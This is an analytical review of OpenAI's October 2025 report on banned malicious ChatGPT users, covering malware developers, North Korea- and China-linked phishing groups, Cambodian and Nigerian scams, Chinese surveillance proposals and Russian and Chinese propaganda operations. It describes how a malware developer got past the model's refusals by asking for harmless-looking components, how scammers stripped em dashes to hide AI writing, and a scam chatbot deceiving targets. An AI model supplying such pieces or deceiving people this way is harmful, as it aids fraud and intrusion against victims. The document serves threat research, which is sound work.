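# OpenAI's October 2025 report on malicious uses of its models

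## What the report is and what it claims

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* is a 37-page report on hackers, scammers, state-linked users and propagandists who used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI published it on 7 October 2025, after banning their accounts. Its seven authors are Ben Nimmo, Kimo Bumanglag, Michael Flossman, Nathaniel Hartley, Lotus Ruan, Jack Stubbs and Albert Zhang. Nimmo is principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team. He previously led threat intelligence at Meta and has spent more than a decade on influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them.

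*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the web page that announced the report, gives the report's conclusion that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain "novel offensive capability" from OpenAI's models. Threat actors are people or groups that carry out hacking, fraud, covert propaganda or similar abuse. A playbook is the established sequence of steps they use to find, deceive or attack their targets. On this account, a fraud ring runs the same scam as before but has ChatGPT write the text messages it used to write itself.

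### The series and the count of 40

OpenAI published its first report on malicious users, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), on 14 February 2024. The company judged then that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks. In May, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five influence operations. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published in October, counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks for the year and presented eleven case studies as a sample. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) added eight cases in February 2025, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) added ten more in June. The June report has the same main title as the October 2025 report.

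The figure of "over 40 networks" in October 2025 continues this tally and covers the whole period since February 2024. The October report itself has only seven case-study chapters: three on hacking, two on influence operations, one on scams, and one on users with apparent links to the Chinese government.

OpenAI uses "network" to mean a set of accounts that it judges to belong to one operation. It doesn't list the 40 networks, say how many accounts they contain, or explain where one network stops and the next begins. Readers can't infer a rule from the chapters, which vary too much in what they cover. The scam chapter alone covers at least four operations (two from Cambodia, one from Myanmar and one from Nigeria). The China chapter covers users who seemed to be acting as individuals, so it is unclear whether they count as a network. In June, OpenAI had grouped several suspected remote-job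 fraud schemes into one chapter and two hacking groups into another. The 2024 total also seems to include a hoax about the use of AI. OpenAI noted that this hoax reached more people than any real use of AI in that report's case studies.

Adding eight, ten and seven to the more than 20 networks counted by October 2024 gives more than 45. That roughly agrees with "over 40", particularly if OpenAI counts a returning operation once. At least two did return, the Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News and an Iranian one known as STORM-2035. The total is believable as an order of magnitude, but it doesn't measure how common abuse is or whether abuse is growing. A cumulative total can only rise, and how fast it rises depends on how many investigators are looking and what they choose to write up. OpenAI also speaks of networks it has "disrupted and reported", which seems to leave out any that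 it banned without publishing.

OpenAI has since continued the series. It published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* in February 2026, with no new total in the executive summary. The most recent report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, followed in October 2026.

### How OpenAI builds a case

OpenAI explained in 2024 that threat actors mostly used its models in the middle of an operation, after acquiring internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before releasing finished posts or malicious software. The company's investigators can therefore read drafts that nobody else sees, but they often have to rely on others to learn what happened to those drafts.

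A case from that year shows the steps. In May 2024 an outside source told OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a hacking group probably based in China, was sending its employees phishing emails, which trick recipients into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. The senders posed as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and attached a file that would have given them control of the victim's computer. OpenAI's filters blocked the emails. Its investigators then examined the campaign's infrastructure and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that also used it. The account users had been asking about known software flaws and about which topics and attachment names would get past a government employee's defenses. The investigators used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarize the conversations, and banned the accounts.

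Leads also come from other sources. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a group of accounts possibly tied to a Cambodian scam, and a public Microsoft report on a set of Iranian websites led it to STORM-2035. Scammers have also texted OpenAI's investigators, apparently because the investigators' numbers were on their lists.

OpenAI's investigators group accounts by the language of their prompts, their hours of activity, and how they seem to divide work. One set of Korean-language accounts in the October 2025 report was active in narrow time windows, with each account apparently keeping to a single technical job. The investigators also search social media for text that the accounts generated, and compare their findings with what security firms have published. In one close match, involving a Chinese-language phishing group, OpenAI found at least one ChatGPT account whose registered email address had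 reportedly also sent phishing messages.

More often the match is partial, and OpenAI hedges. The Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign the security firm Trellix had tied to North Korea, but OpenAI declined to attribute them to North Korea on its own evidence. Nimmo gave a reason for such caution in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a public conversation posted on the day the report was published. Stop News pushes the Kremlin's line on Ukraine and Africa and looks at first like a government operation, but its operators also used ChatGPT to advertise unlicensed online gambling, which makes more sense for a marketing firm with several clients.

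Once OpenAI is satisfied, it "disrupts" the network, which means it bans the accounts and, where it sees fit, shares identifying details with partners. The sharing can matter more than the ban. In one earlier case, people using accounts with possible links to North Korea were debugging code that contained previously unknown web addresses for malicious files. OpenAI passed the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now detect the files.

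A ban by itself cuts an operation off from only one company's models. Nimmo told the OpenAI audience that after OpenAI banned A2Z, an influence operation focused on Azerbaijan and its neighbors, the operation's social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks. They then resumed without OpenAI's models. Some months later Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had caught and banned the same operation. Nimmo did not know where it had gone after that.

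### The gray zone

Many of these people's requests would look harmless on their own. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests, such as translating a text, fixing code or creating a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on who asks and why. Someone using one of the Korean-language accounts asked for help converting a Chrome extension to Safari, as a software developer might. A Chinese propaganda network asked for lists of common Tibetan names, as a novelist might, but OpenAI had seen the same request before from people naming fake social media profiles.

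OpenAI says its models consistently refused openly malicious requests. The hackers instead asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Refusals can prevent only some misuse, because a model that refused every such piece would be useless to honest programmers. A single prompt is also rarely enough to establish misuse, so the investigators look for patterns across an account or a cluster of accounts.

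The report's finding that operators add AI to their existing methods may well be right, but it doesn't rest on a random sample, which limits how far it can be generalized. When a request is ambiguous, the grounds for suspicion are often something already on record about the person asking, such as an email address in another firm's report or a known style of fake profile. Operators with a record are therefore easier to recognize, and they are also the people most likely to be adding AI to methods they already had. Nimmo remarked that many of the influence operations OpenAI disrupted were already known to researchers and had been running for years before they took up ChatGPT.

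### How the chapters work

Five of the seven chapters use the same four headings. "Actor" covers who was behind the accounts, as far as OpenAI can tell, and "behavior" covers how they operated. "Completions", meaning the model's outputs, covers the text or code they sought from the model. "Impact" covers what resulted. OpenAI adapted the scheme in 2024 from one that uses "content" as the third heading, which it credits to Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation. The chapters on scams and on China are organized more loosely, by theme.

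The report assesses "impact" differently for influence operations and hacking. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale of how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Under "impact" in the hacking chapters, OpenAI notes the bans and judges whether the model gave the hackers anything new. It doesn't count victims or stolen passwords, because the attacks took place outside ChatGPT.

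### What exactly OpenAI claims

The executive summary identifies several trends across the cases. Threat actors increasingly use AI models from more than one company, such as by having ChatGPT write prompts for another company's video generator. Some try to hide their use of AI. One scam network asked the model to remove em dashes, which many people online take as a sign of AI writing. Some users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies asked for help with proposals to monitor social media on a large scale.

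The central claim, listed first, is that threat actors added AI to "their existing workflows" and did not design new ones around it. The report and the web page differ slightly in wording, and they also differ in scope. In the report, the statement about "novel offensive capabilities" appears in a paragraph on hacking, but on the web page Nimmo and colleagues apply it to threat actors in general.

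One can read the claim in three ways, and they are far from equivalent.

OpenAI asserts that AI brought no new kind of attack. It found "no evidence of new tactics", and the hacking it observed followed familiar patterns.

"Novel offensive capability" could mean a capability that threat actors could not have got elsewhere. OpenAI also says the models provided nothing of this kind, and that statement is the best guide to what the phrase means in the report. In the chapter on a Russian-speaking malware developer, OpenAI found no sign of capabilities that the developer could not have got from "multiple publicly available resources". This standard depends on what the public can find, not on what this developer could have done unaided. Someone with no training may have access to every manual and still be unable to build the tool. By this definition, a model that builds it for them has added no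 novel capability.

OpenAI had used almost the same wording about SweetSpecter a year earlier. The claim is compatible with the "limited, incremental capabilities" of February 2024, because doing an old thing somewhat better is not a novel ability. It is also specific to its time. In October 2024 OpenAI tied its conclusion to an assessment of GPT-4o, one of its models at the time, and a year later Nimmo, who spoke of "evolution rather than revolution", also said that the tools were changing very quickly. In the 2025 report, OpenAI mostly writes that it found *no evidence* of novel capabilities, which is weaker than saying there were none. It says outright that the model introduced none only in the chapter on the Chinese-language phishing group.

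OpenAI does say that threat actors gained speed and scale from AI, and its headline sentence includes the words "to move faster". All the scam operations it banned in 2025 used AI primarily to scale up and save effort. The phishing group wanted to make fewer language errors, write code faster and fix failures faster. Anyone who cites the report as proof that AI makes no difference to attackers has misread it. OpenAI does not say how large the difference is, and the report contains no before-and-after comparison of hours worked, messages sent or people deceived.

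## The hacking cases: OpenAI's argument that AI brought speed and no new abilities

Without such a comparison, OpenAI's argument that hackers gained no new abilities depends on what they asked ChatGPT to do and what they built with its answers. The three hacking chapters support the argument best.

A hacker who wants to steal passwords or files has to get a program onto the victim's computer, hide it from security software, send it orders and bring the stolen data out. Hackers did all of this long before chatbots existed, and almost every request in the three chapters concerns one of these steps. OpenAI sorts the Russian-language and Chinese-language requests into the categories of a framework Microsoft published in 2024, which covers tasks such as evading detection and gathering information about a target. OpenAI does not describe a model carrying out an attack itself in any of the three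 cases.

### A Russian-speaking malware developer

OpenAI connected one small set of accounts to a Russian-speaking operator who worked through proxy servers and short-lived hosting. It says the accounts "appear to be affiliated" with Russian-speaking criminal groups, because the account holders posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The posts are better evidence of a criminal link than language alone, but outsiders can't check that link because OpenAI names neither the channel nor any group.

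The operator was working on a remote-access trojan, a malicious program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. The operator also asked about tools for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency and for avoiding antivirus software. The operator returned to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI takes as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing.

ChatGPT refused direct requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and for a keylogger (which records what a victim types), and the operator asked for components instead. The three hacking chapters describe no other specific refusals. OpenAI says its models consistently refused openly malicious requests. That may be true of the other two cases, but the report gives no examples from them.

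OpenAI says the components were not malicious in themselves, and that is plainly right for some of them, such as a script that packs files into an archive and uploads it. Others are harder to call ordinary. By OpenAI's own account, the operator used ChatGPT to produce working code for extracting passwords saved in a browser, getting around Windows security warnings and replacing what a victim had copied to the clipboard. Security professionals write code like this to test their clients' defenses, so it has a legitimate use. OpenAI says its models refused requests that were clearly malicious and had no such use, but that category is narrow. The refusals stopped the operator from getting certain complete malicious programs, but the operator still obtained many of the components.

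OpenAI's argument is stronger on the question of skill. Writing many of the prompts required deep knowledge of Windows, and a person with that knowledge could probably find the answers elsewhere. Other requests were for chores, such as generating passwords in bulk and automating job applications. In both cases, the model would mostly have saved time.

However, OpenAI describes the developer in the chapter's subtitle as "vibe-coding", slang for having an AI write software from plain descriptions, often without studying the result. If the developer worked that way, ChatGPT may have supplied code that they could not have written. OpenAI's conclusion would still hold, because OpenAI measures new abilities against what is publicly available. OpenAI does not know whether the developer finished the trojan or used it on anyone.

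### Korean-language operators

Each of the Korean-language accounts kept to one narrow technical job. OpenAI had fairly good reasons to suspect that a particular government was behind them but declined to name it.

The suspicion comes from Trellix's *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt*, published in August 2025. Between March and July of that year, hackers sent at least 19 phishing emails to embassies and foreign ministries, mostly to diplomatic missions in Seoul. They posed as real diplomats and officials, and attached what looked like meeting minutes or invitations, including one to a US Independence Day celebration. Opening the attachment installed XenoRAT, a remote-access trojan. The hackers used GitHub, a code-sharing website, for command and control (sending orders to infected computers and receiving data from them). Trellix found servers in the campaign that matched those of Kimsuky, a North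 Korean espionage group, and attributed the campaign to it.

OpenAI saw some of the same habits. The account holders were experimenting with GitHub and cloud storage, and they worked on stealing browser passwords and on web pages that imitated human-verification checks. They also drafted phishing emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency and made to look like messages from government bodies or financial companies. These don't closely resemble the diplomatic invitations in Trellix's report. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious programs in the embassy campaign, but it thought the same people might be behind the accounts and the campaign.

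OpenAI also found working hours consistent with two time zones, one used in China and the other in Korea. Trellix had found the same split, with 62 percent of the activity it analyzed in the Chinese time zone and 35.5 percent in the Korean one. The embassy hackers stopped work completely for the three days of China's Qingming festival in April and for several days around Labor Day in May, but their breaks matched North Korean holidays only about a third of the time. Trellix considered three explanations: North Koreans working from China, a Chinese group imitating Kimsuky, or the two countries cooperating. It settled on North Korea as the sponsor but had medium confidence that the operators were in China or culturally Chinese.

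OpenAI had less evidence than Trellix. The Korean language, the hours and the subject matter all fit North Korean hackers, but each also fits other people. OpenAI adds that it blocks access to its services from North Korea. North Korean users could still work from abroad, but the block made it unlikely that a direct connection from the country would confirm who they were. OpenAI's caution seems right to me, and it doesn't weaken the main argument, because what the model did for these people does not depend on their nationality.

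Of the three cases, this one nevertheless gives that argument the weakest support. OpenAI found no evidence that the operators gained capabilities "beyond what is already publicly available". Many of their requests were for work that honest developers also do, such as a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store. But although OpenAI could see what help the operators wanted, it could not match any of the answers to a finished attack, so it knew very little about how useful the answers were.

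### A Chinese-language phishing group

OpenAI knew more about the Chinese-language accounts because two security firms were already following the people who seemed to be using them. Volexity calls the group UTA0388, and Proofpoint calls it UNK_DROPPITCH, with the UNK_ prefix it uses for activity it hasn't watched long enough to name permanently. The strongest link between the accounts and the group was an email address that appeared in both a ChatGPT account and reported phishing messages.

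The group targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organizations of ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI judged that these targets and the use of Chinese had the hallmarks of work to meet the Chinese government's intelligence needs. It did not name an agency or a contractor.

The group often asked ChatGPT for writing, typically a short, polite email from an invented academic, company or conference organizer, in English, Japanese, or simplified or traditional Chinese. The users then asked for small changes, such as a different tone, a term more common in the target's region or a reference to a particular institution. They also asked for help with code for basic command and control, with protecting the command-and-control traffic and with setting up widely available scanning tools.

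OpenAI rated the developers as competent but unsophisticated and their malware as low to middling in maturity. In one exchange they discussed the details of encrypting their traffic, but they still protected it with a single fixed key, a beginner's shortcut. They also carefully adjusted the wording of their emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

This is the best evidence in the report for OpenAI's view. The users had ready access to expert help, at least on encryption, but their software stayed mediocre. If lack of access to knowledge had been holding them back, their software would probably have been better. OpenAI concluded that they were mainly seeking "incremental efficiency" in their existing work and had gained no new ability.

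One of the group's projects is some evidence against OpenAI's argument that AI gave hackers no new abilities. Its members used ChatGPT to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI model. They seemed to want a system that would read web pages, list people to target and write each of them something likely to interest them. OpenAI could not confirm whether they built it or which model they would have used.

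### What the targets received

Security firms' findings are a useful test of OpenAI's argument because the firms saw the emails and malware that reached the targets, while OpenAI saw the group's requests to its models. However, OpenAI relied on some of the same firms to identify the group.

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes the group's activity in the spring of 2025. The group posed as a fictitious investment firm and wrote to analysts at large investment banks who covered Taiwanese chip companies. Opening the download installed HealthKick, a simple backdoor (a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer). A later tool was so crude that it treated its own server's greeting as a command. Proofpoint also noticed typing errors in the commands sent to infected machines and inferred that someone was still entering them by hand at that stage of the attack.

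Volexity followed the group's campaigns from June to August 2025 and published its findings, *APT Meets GPT*, in the same week as OpenAI's report. In their emails, the hackers posed as senior researchers and analysts at institutions they had made up. According to The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, they used fake identities and lures in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. OpenAI mentions only the first three languages. Its list may be incomplete, or the group may have used another tool for French and German.

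In later waves, the hackers often exchanged messages with the target to build trust before sending the malicious link. Volexity identified five variants of the malware, which it calls GOVERSHELL, counting HealthKick as the earliest, and dated their first appearances to April, June, early July, mid-July and September. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes a progression from basic versions to ones that communicated over encrypted web connections. That progression matches the help the account holders had asked ChatGPT for, and OpenAI noticed similarities between their code and GOVERSHELL.

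So far this looks like incremental efficiency. The group wanted the same kind of access as before, and it got there with fake identities and fairly simple software. One of the July variants even contained an update command that did nothing. The succession of versions may reflect faster programming with AI, but nobody has shown how quickly the group would have produced them without it. (AI's part in such work has grown since: TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) has China-aligned groups using generative AI to sharpen exploits and build malware.)

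The emails are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's argument. Infosecurity Magazine reports that some mixed English, Mandarin and German in a single message. The hackers sent up to 26 emails within three days. The downloads sometimes contained pornographic videos, nonsense text or Buddhist chants alongside the malware. Volexity thought this incoherence was typical of automation that does not understand its context. It concluded with medium confidence that automation, "LLM or otherwise", had written and sent some of the material "with little to no human oversight". LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

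Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital attacks on civil society, later found similar emails. Their paper *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the World Uyghur Congress, an advocacy organization, received around July 2025. The email led to HealthKick and claimed to come from "Amelia Chavez" of a human rights research institute, but the researchers could find no trace of her or the institute. A Tibetan activist got nearly the same email, with a different location and a different organization for the sender. It gave three different names for its sender, which the researchers thought might be AI hallucinations, or details invented by a model.

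People who send phishing emails under many names also get them mixed up, so such mistakes may not point to a machine. Brown and colleagues also studied a separate campaign against journalists in which the names didn't match. In that campaign, the wrong names belonged to real people whom the hackers were impersonating or, apparently, to other characters they had invented, as you would expect from a person juggling several identities. In the activity that Brown and colleagues connect with Volexity's findings, the names looked random, which makes automation more likely but doesn't show what kind. An ordinary script that fills in a template could attach the wrong name to an email, and a script that pads downloads with whatever files are at hand would explain the videos better than a language model does.

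The number of emails doesn't settle the question either, because one person could write 26 short emails in three days. That is a faster pace than in the embassy campaign, where Trellix counted at least 19 emails in almost five months, though each firm sees only part of what hackers send. The embassy hackers also took much more care and timed many of their lures to match real diplomatic events. UTA0388 seems to have accepted worse emails in order to send more. Volexity could not say whether this had worked, but it expected that sending so many would give the hackers many chances of getting in, even with some emails in the wrong language.

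If Volexity is right that human oversight was missing, "incremental efficiency" is a poor description of what the group was doing. A hacker who asks ChatGPT to polish an email still chooses the recipient, reads the result and sends it. If software does all of that, the work is organized differently, and OpenAI's broader statement that threat actors were not building new workflows around AI would need an exception. That would not settle whether the gain in volume should count as a new capability.

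OpenAI's narrower statement, that its own model introduced no novel capability, could still be true. The users OpenAI observed took care over tone and regional vocabulary, while some of the emails Volexity collected look as though nobody had read them. The group may have drafted templates in ChatGPT and left the rest to a script, or it may have built the DeepSeek system after all. Volexity's wording doesn't make clear whether the software that sent the emails used a language model.

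## Scams, surveillance proposals and propaganda: the same argument in other fields

Unlike hackers, who need working code, fraudsters and propagandists mostly need people to believe something. So outside hacking, OpenAI's argument that threat actors fit AI into old methods depends on whether AI helps them reach more people or persuade people more easily.

### Scams

OpenAI divides the typical online scam into a ping, a zing and a sting. The ping is the first contact, often a text message or a social media ad. The zing stirs up excitement about easy money or fear of losing some. In the sting, the scammer takes the target's money or valuable information.

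One network, probably based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to American phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. The messages invited people to WhatsApp groups whose names resembled that of a legitimate investment firm. A newcomer quickly saw half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers had made up the conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block, probably to give the impression of a lively group of successful traders. Eventually the supposed expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers claimed that a competitor had falsely reported them.

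Con artists planted fake customers in crowds long before chatbots existed. In this scam, AI mainly provided fluent English for people who worked in Chinese. The scammers translated the conversation all at once, so none of its messages could respond to what the newcomer typed. At this stage, then, they were using AI to translate and relying on a fixed script to persuade.

A second Cambodian network relied on ChatGPT more heavily. It had the model invent detailed biographies for investment experts and employees of fake trading firms, and write in their voices. The scammers often pasted in what seemed to be a target's messages and asked ChatGPT to reply in character. A Nigerian operation asked for step-by-step advice on using ads to reach wealthy people in Latin America, and had ChatGPT check its proposed ads against a platform's published rules. But OpenAI says most of the scammers' requests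 were for simple tasks such as translation.

Some requests involved no deception. A scam center (a site where organized crime groups run online fraud with many workers), very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to write schedules and internal announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. Some of its operators also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. The administrative tasks are good evidence for OpenAI's view, because any business with a large staff has them and AI makes them cheaper.

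The Cambodian scammers had ChatGPT leave out em dashes, which removed a clue to AI writing that some targets might have noticed. Leaving them out takes no skill, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how much scam text comes from AI.

### An automated receptionist

In February 2026 OpenAI described a more automated scam. "Date Bait", which very probably came from Cambodia, targeted Indonesian men through paid ads for a fake dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. The scammers aimed the ads at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked the target to choose from a menu of women and relationships, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

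There, human workers took part, using ChatGPT alongside software that called OpenAI's models automatically. They steered the target to a fake dating platform, where an AI-written feed congratulated invented clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment, such as buying a "VIP card" or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". They had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed how much they hoped to take from each person at that stage. In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of the time it was closer to $1,200.)

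"Date Bait" still follows the sequence of ping, zing and sting, and OpenAI thinks the targeted ads did much to draw people in. But a fake receptionist used to need a worker for every conversation, or at least every few, while a chatbot can hold as many conversations as the ads bring in. OpenAI calls the combination of manual prompting and an automated chatbot unusual. The case fits the claim that scammers keep their old playbooks better than it fits the claim that they keep their existing workflows.

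It is unclear how much the scammers gained from this. OpenAI writes that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Those entries suggest hundreds of targets at a time, not all of whom were necessarily defrauded, and thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

### Three checks for every scam?

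OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it to commit them. An OpenAI investigator gave ChatGPT a screenshot of a text message from scammers posing as TikTok recruiters, and it recognized the scam.

The report doesn't explain how OpenAI made the estimate, including whether it counted messages, conversations or users, or whether it counted scam checks and scam uses in the same way. It says people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month", which allows a rough calculation. Suppose there are 3 million checks a month and OpenAI counts scam uses in the same unit. If checks outnumber scam uses by at most three to one, there are at least 3 million ÷ 3 = 1 million scam uses a month. At a ratio of two to one, there would be 1.5 million. (Taken literally, "three times more often" could mean four times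 as often, which would lower the minimum to 750,000.) A larger number of checks may sound more reassuring, but at the same ratio it implies more scam uses.

Requests to check for scams are also easier to count than requests that help scammers. Someone who wants to check a message usually says so, but a scammer might ask for a translation, which OpenAI can count as a scam use only if it recognizes the scammer. Every scam use it misses makes the ratio of checks to scam uses look better than it is, which may be why OpenAI wrote "up to".

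Even an exact ratio of scam checks to scammers' uses of ChatGPT would not show whether it prevents more harm than it causes. A scammer can send one AI-written text message to thousands of people, while a check normally protects only the person who makes it, who is already suspicious and might have refused to pay anyway. On the other hand, some scammers' uses, such as making a dormitory list, take no money from anyone, many scam messages get no reply, and a single check can save someone's life savings. Comparing the harm would require knowing how much money people lost to scams that used ChatGPT and how much they saved through checks. OpenAI gives neither figure, nor does it say how often ChatGPT mistakes a scam for a genuine offer. It says only that, for every scam operation in the report, it saw ChatGPT help people correctly identify the scam.

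### Surveillance proposals and profiles of critics

The users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies mostly asked for help with documents. One of them, who may have been connecting from China through a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location), asked for promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe" that was supposedly for a government client. The user said it could scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content.

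Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region of northwestern China. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were traveling. The proposal did not define that category.

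A proposal for a system doesn't show that anyone built or ran it. OpenAI says neither user had ChatGPT carry out any monitoring, and the second asked only for a general proposal. OpenAI could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used either tool, or what technology the warning system would involve. The "probe" might have been a working product, a plan, or a contractor's sales pitch.

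These cases provide little evidence about whether AI gives a government new powers of surveillance. A state that holds both bookings and police records could match them with ordinary database software, without a language model. AI is better suited to reading posts on six platforms and sorting them by political content, but nobody asked ChatGPT to do that. The report also covers only a selection of such users. A government that wanted to automate monitoring would have little reason to depend on an American company's chatbot, and OpenAI's later report on China's "cyber special operations" describes the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

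Other users asked ChatGPT to look into particular critics. One wanted to know who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another wanted the names of the people behind a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include the funding sources or the organizers' names. A third user asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including news about the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday. OpenAI compares some of this to searching the web, which seems fair for these requests. The comparison would be less reassuring if a model had gathered scattered public facts into a profile of a critic, because such a profile can put someone in danger even if every fact in it is public.

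In *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*, a CNN story, Lyngaas and Sciutto quote a reply from Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington: "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China." Liu added that China was building its own system of AI governance that emphasized balancing development and security. The quoted remarks don't address the "probe" or the warning system. Nimmo told CNN that the Chinese Communist Party had long watched its own population and now hoped AI would make it "a little bit better" at doing so. That matches what OpenAI says about the hackers, though the evidence here is about what officials or contractors wanted, with almost none about the results.

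### Measuring propaganda

OpenAI has better evidence of results for influence operations, because anyone can see how many people follow an account or share a post. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published in 2020, defined the scale's six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
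3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Nimmo based the scale on what outsiders can observe, because they rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve. An operation in a high category spread its content widely but did not necessarily change anyone's mind.

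The operators of Stop News, the returning Russian operation, typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked for a video script and had the model translate the script into French. In the most complex cases, they cut the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. Some of the videos featured an AI-generated newsreader. One video's French caption had a grammatical error that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so somebody had probably transcribed the caption from the audio without checking it.

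The audience was small. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The YouTube and TikTok channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. The 56 TikTok videos averaged 105 likes, and their views ranged from 87 to 63,300. The 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, including 37,000 for a single video. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

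OpenAI lowered Stop News from Category 3, its 2024 rating, to Category 2. The change corrects an overestimate of the operation's reach in 2024 and doesn't mean that the operation had lost ground. The earlier rating relied largely on apparent partnerships with websites based in Britain. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign online interference, and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction.

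The other influence operation in the report was new. OpenAI named it "Nine—emdash Line" after the Nine-Dash Line, the boundary China draws around most of the South China Sea, and after the em dashes that its operators, unlike the Cambodian scammers, left in their text. The operation, which may have come from China, generated English posts accusing Vietnam of environmental damage and attacking the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, as well as batches of Cantonese comments disparaging Hong Kong democracy activists. One operator generated a reply praising activists whom another of the operation's accounts had just criticized.

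This operation was also in Category 2. Often the only replies to its posts came from its own accounts, many of which used stock photos or default usernames. The operators asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge and how to get others to post under an existing hashtag about immigrants' stories, but the advice didn't win them a following. OpenAI concluded that AI had given the operators "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability" in their research requests. The Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of the network on X, where it had kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

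### "Dark Clark" and AI's part in success

A year later OpenAI reported a far more successful operation, in which AI seems to have played a smaller part. "Dark Clark" was run from Russia and targeted Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category 5, the highest rating it had yet given to an operation it disrupted. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content.

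They instead used people, hiring researchers in Latin America through a "Social Research Center" that they ran behind a fake persona called Mia Clark. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

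The high rating seems to come from a different scheme. The operators said that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, Peru, posing as the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report on it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

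The rating could arguably be too high or too low. A single politician's reaction is weak evidence for Category 5, but a school that holds an event because of fake instructions has arguably taken "concrete action", which would put the operation in Category 6. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports to superiors are poor evidence of success. The operation still had much more impact than Stop News, which got only a handful of retweets.

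AI may still have contributed to these operations. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI also can't see what the operators did with other companies' models. And "Dark Clark" differed from the two weaker operations in many ways, including its paid staff, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of AI.

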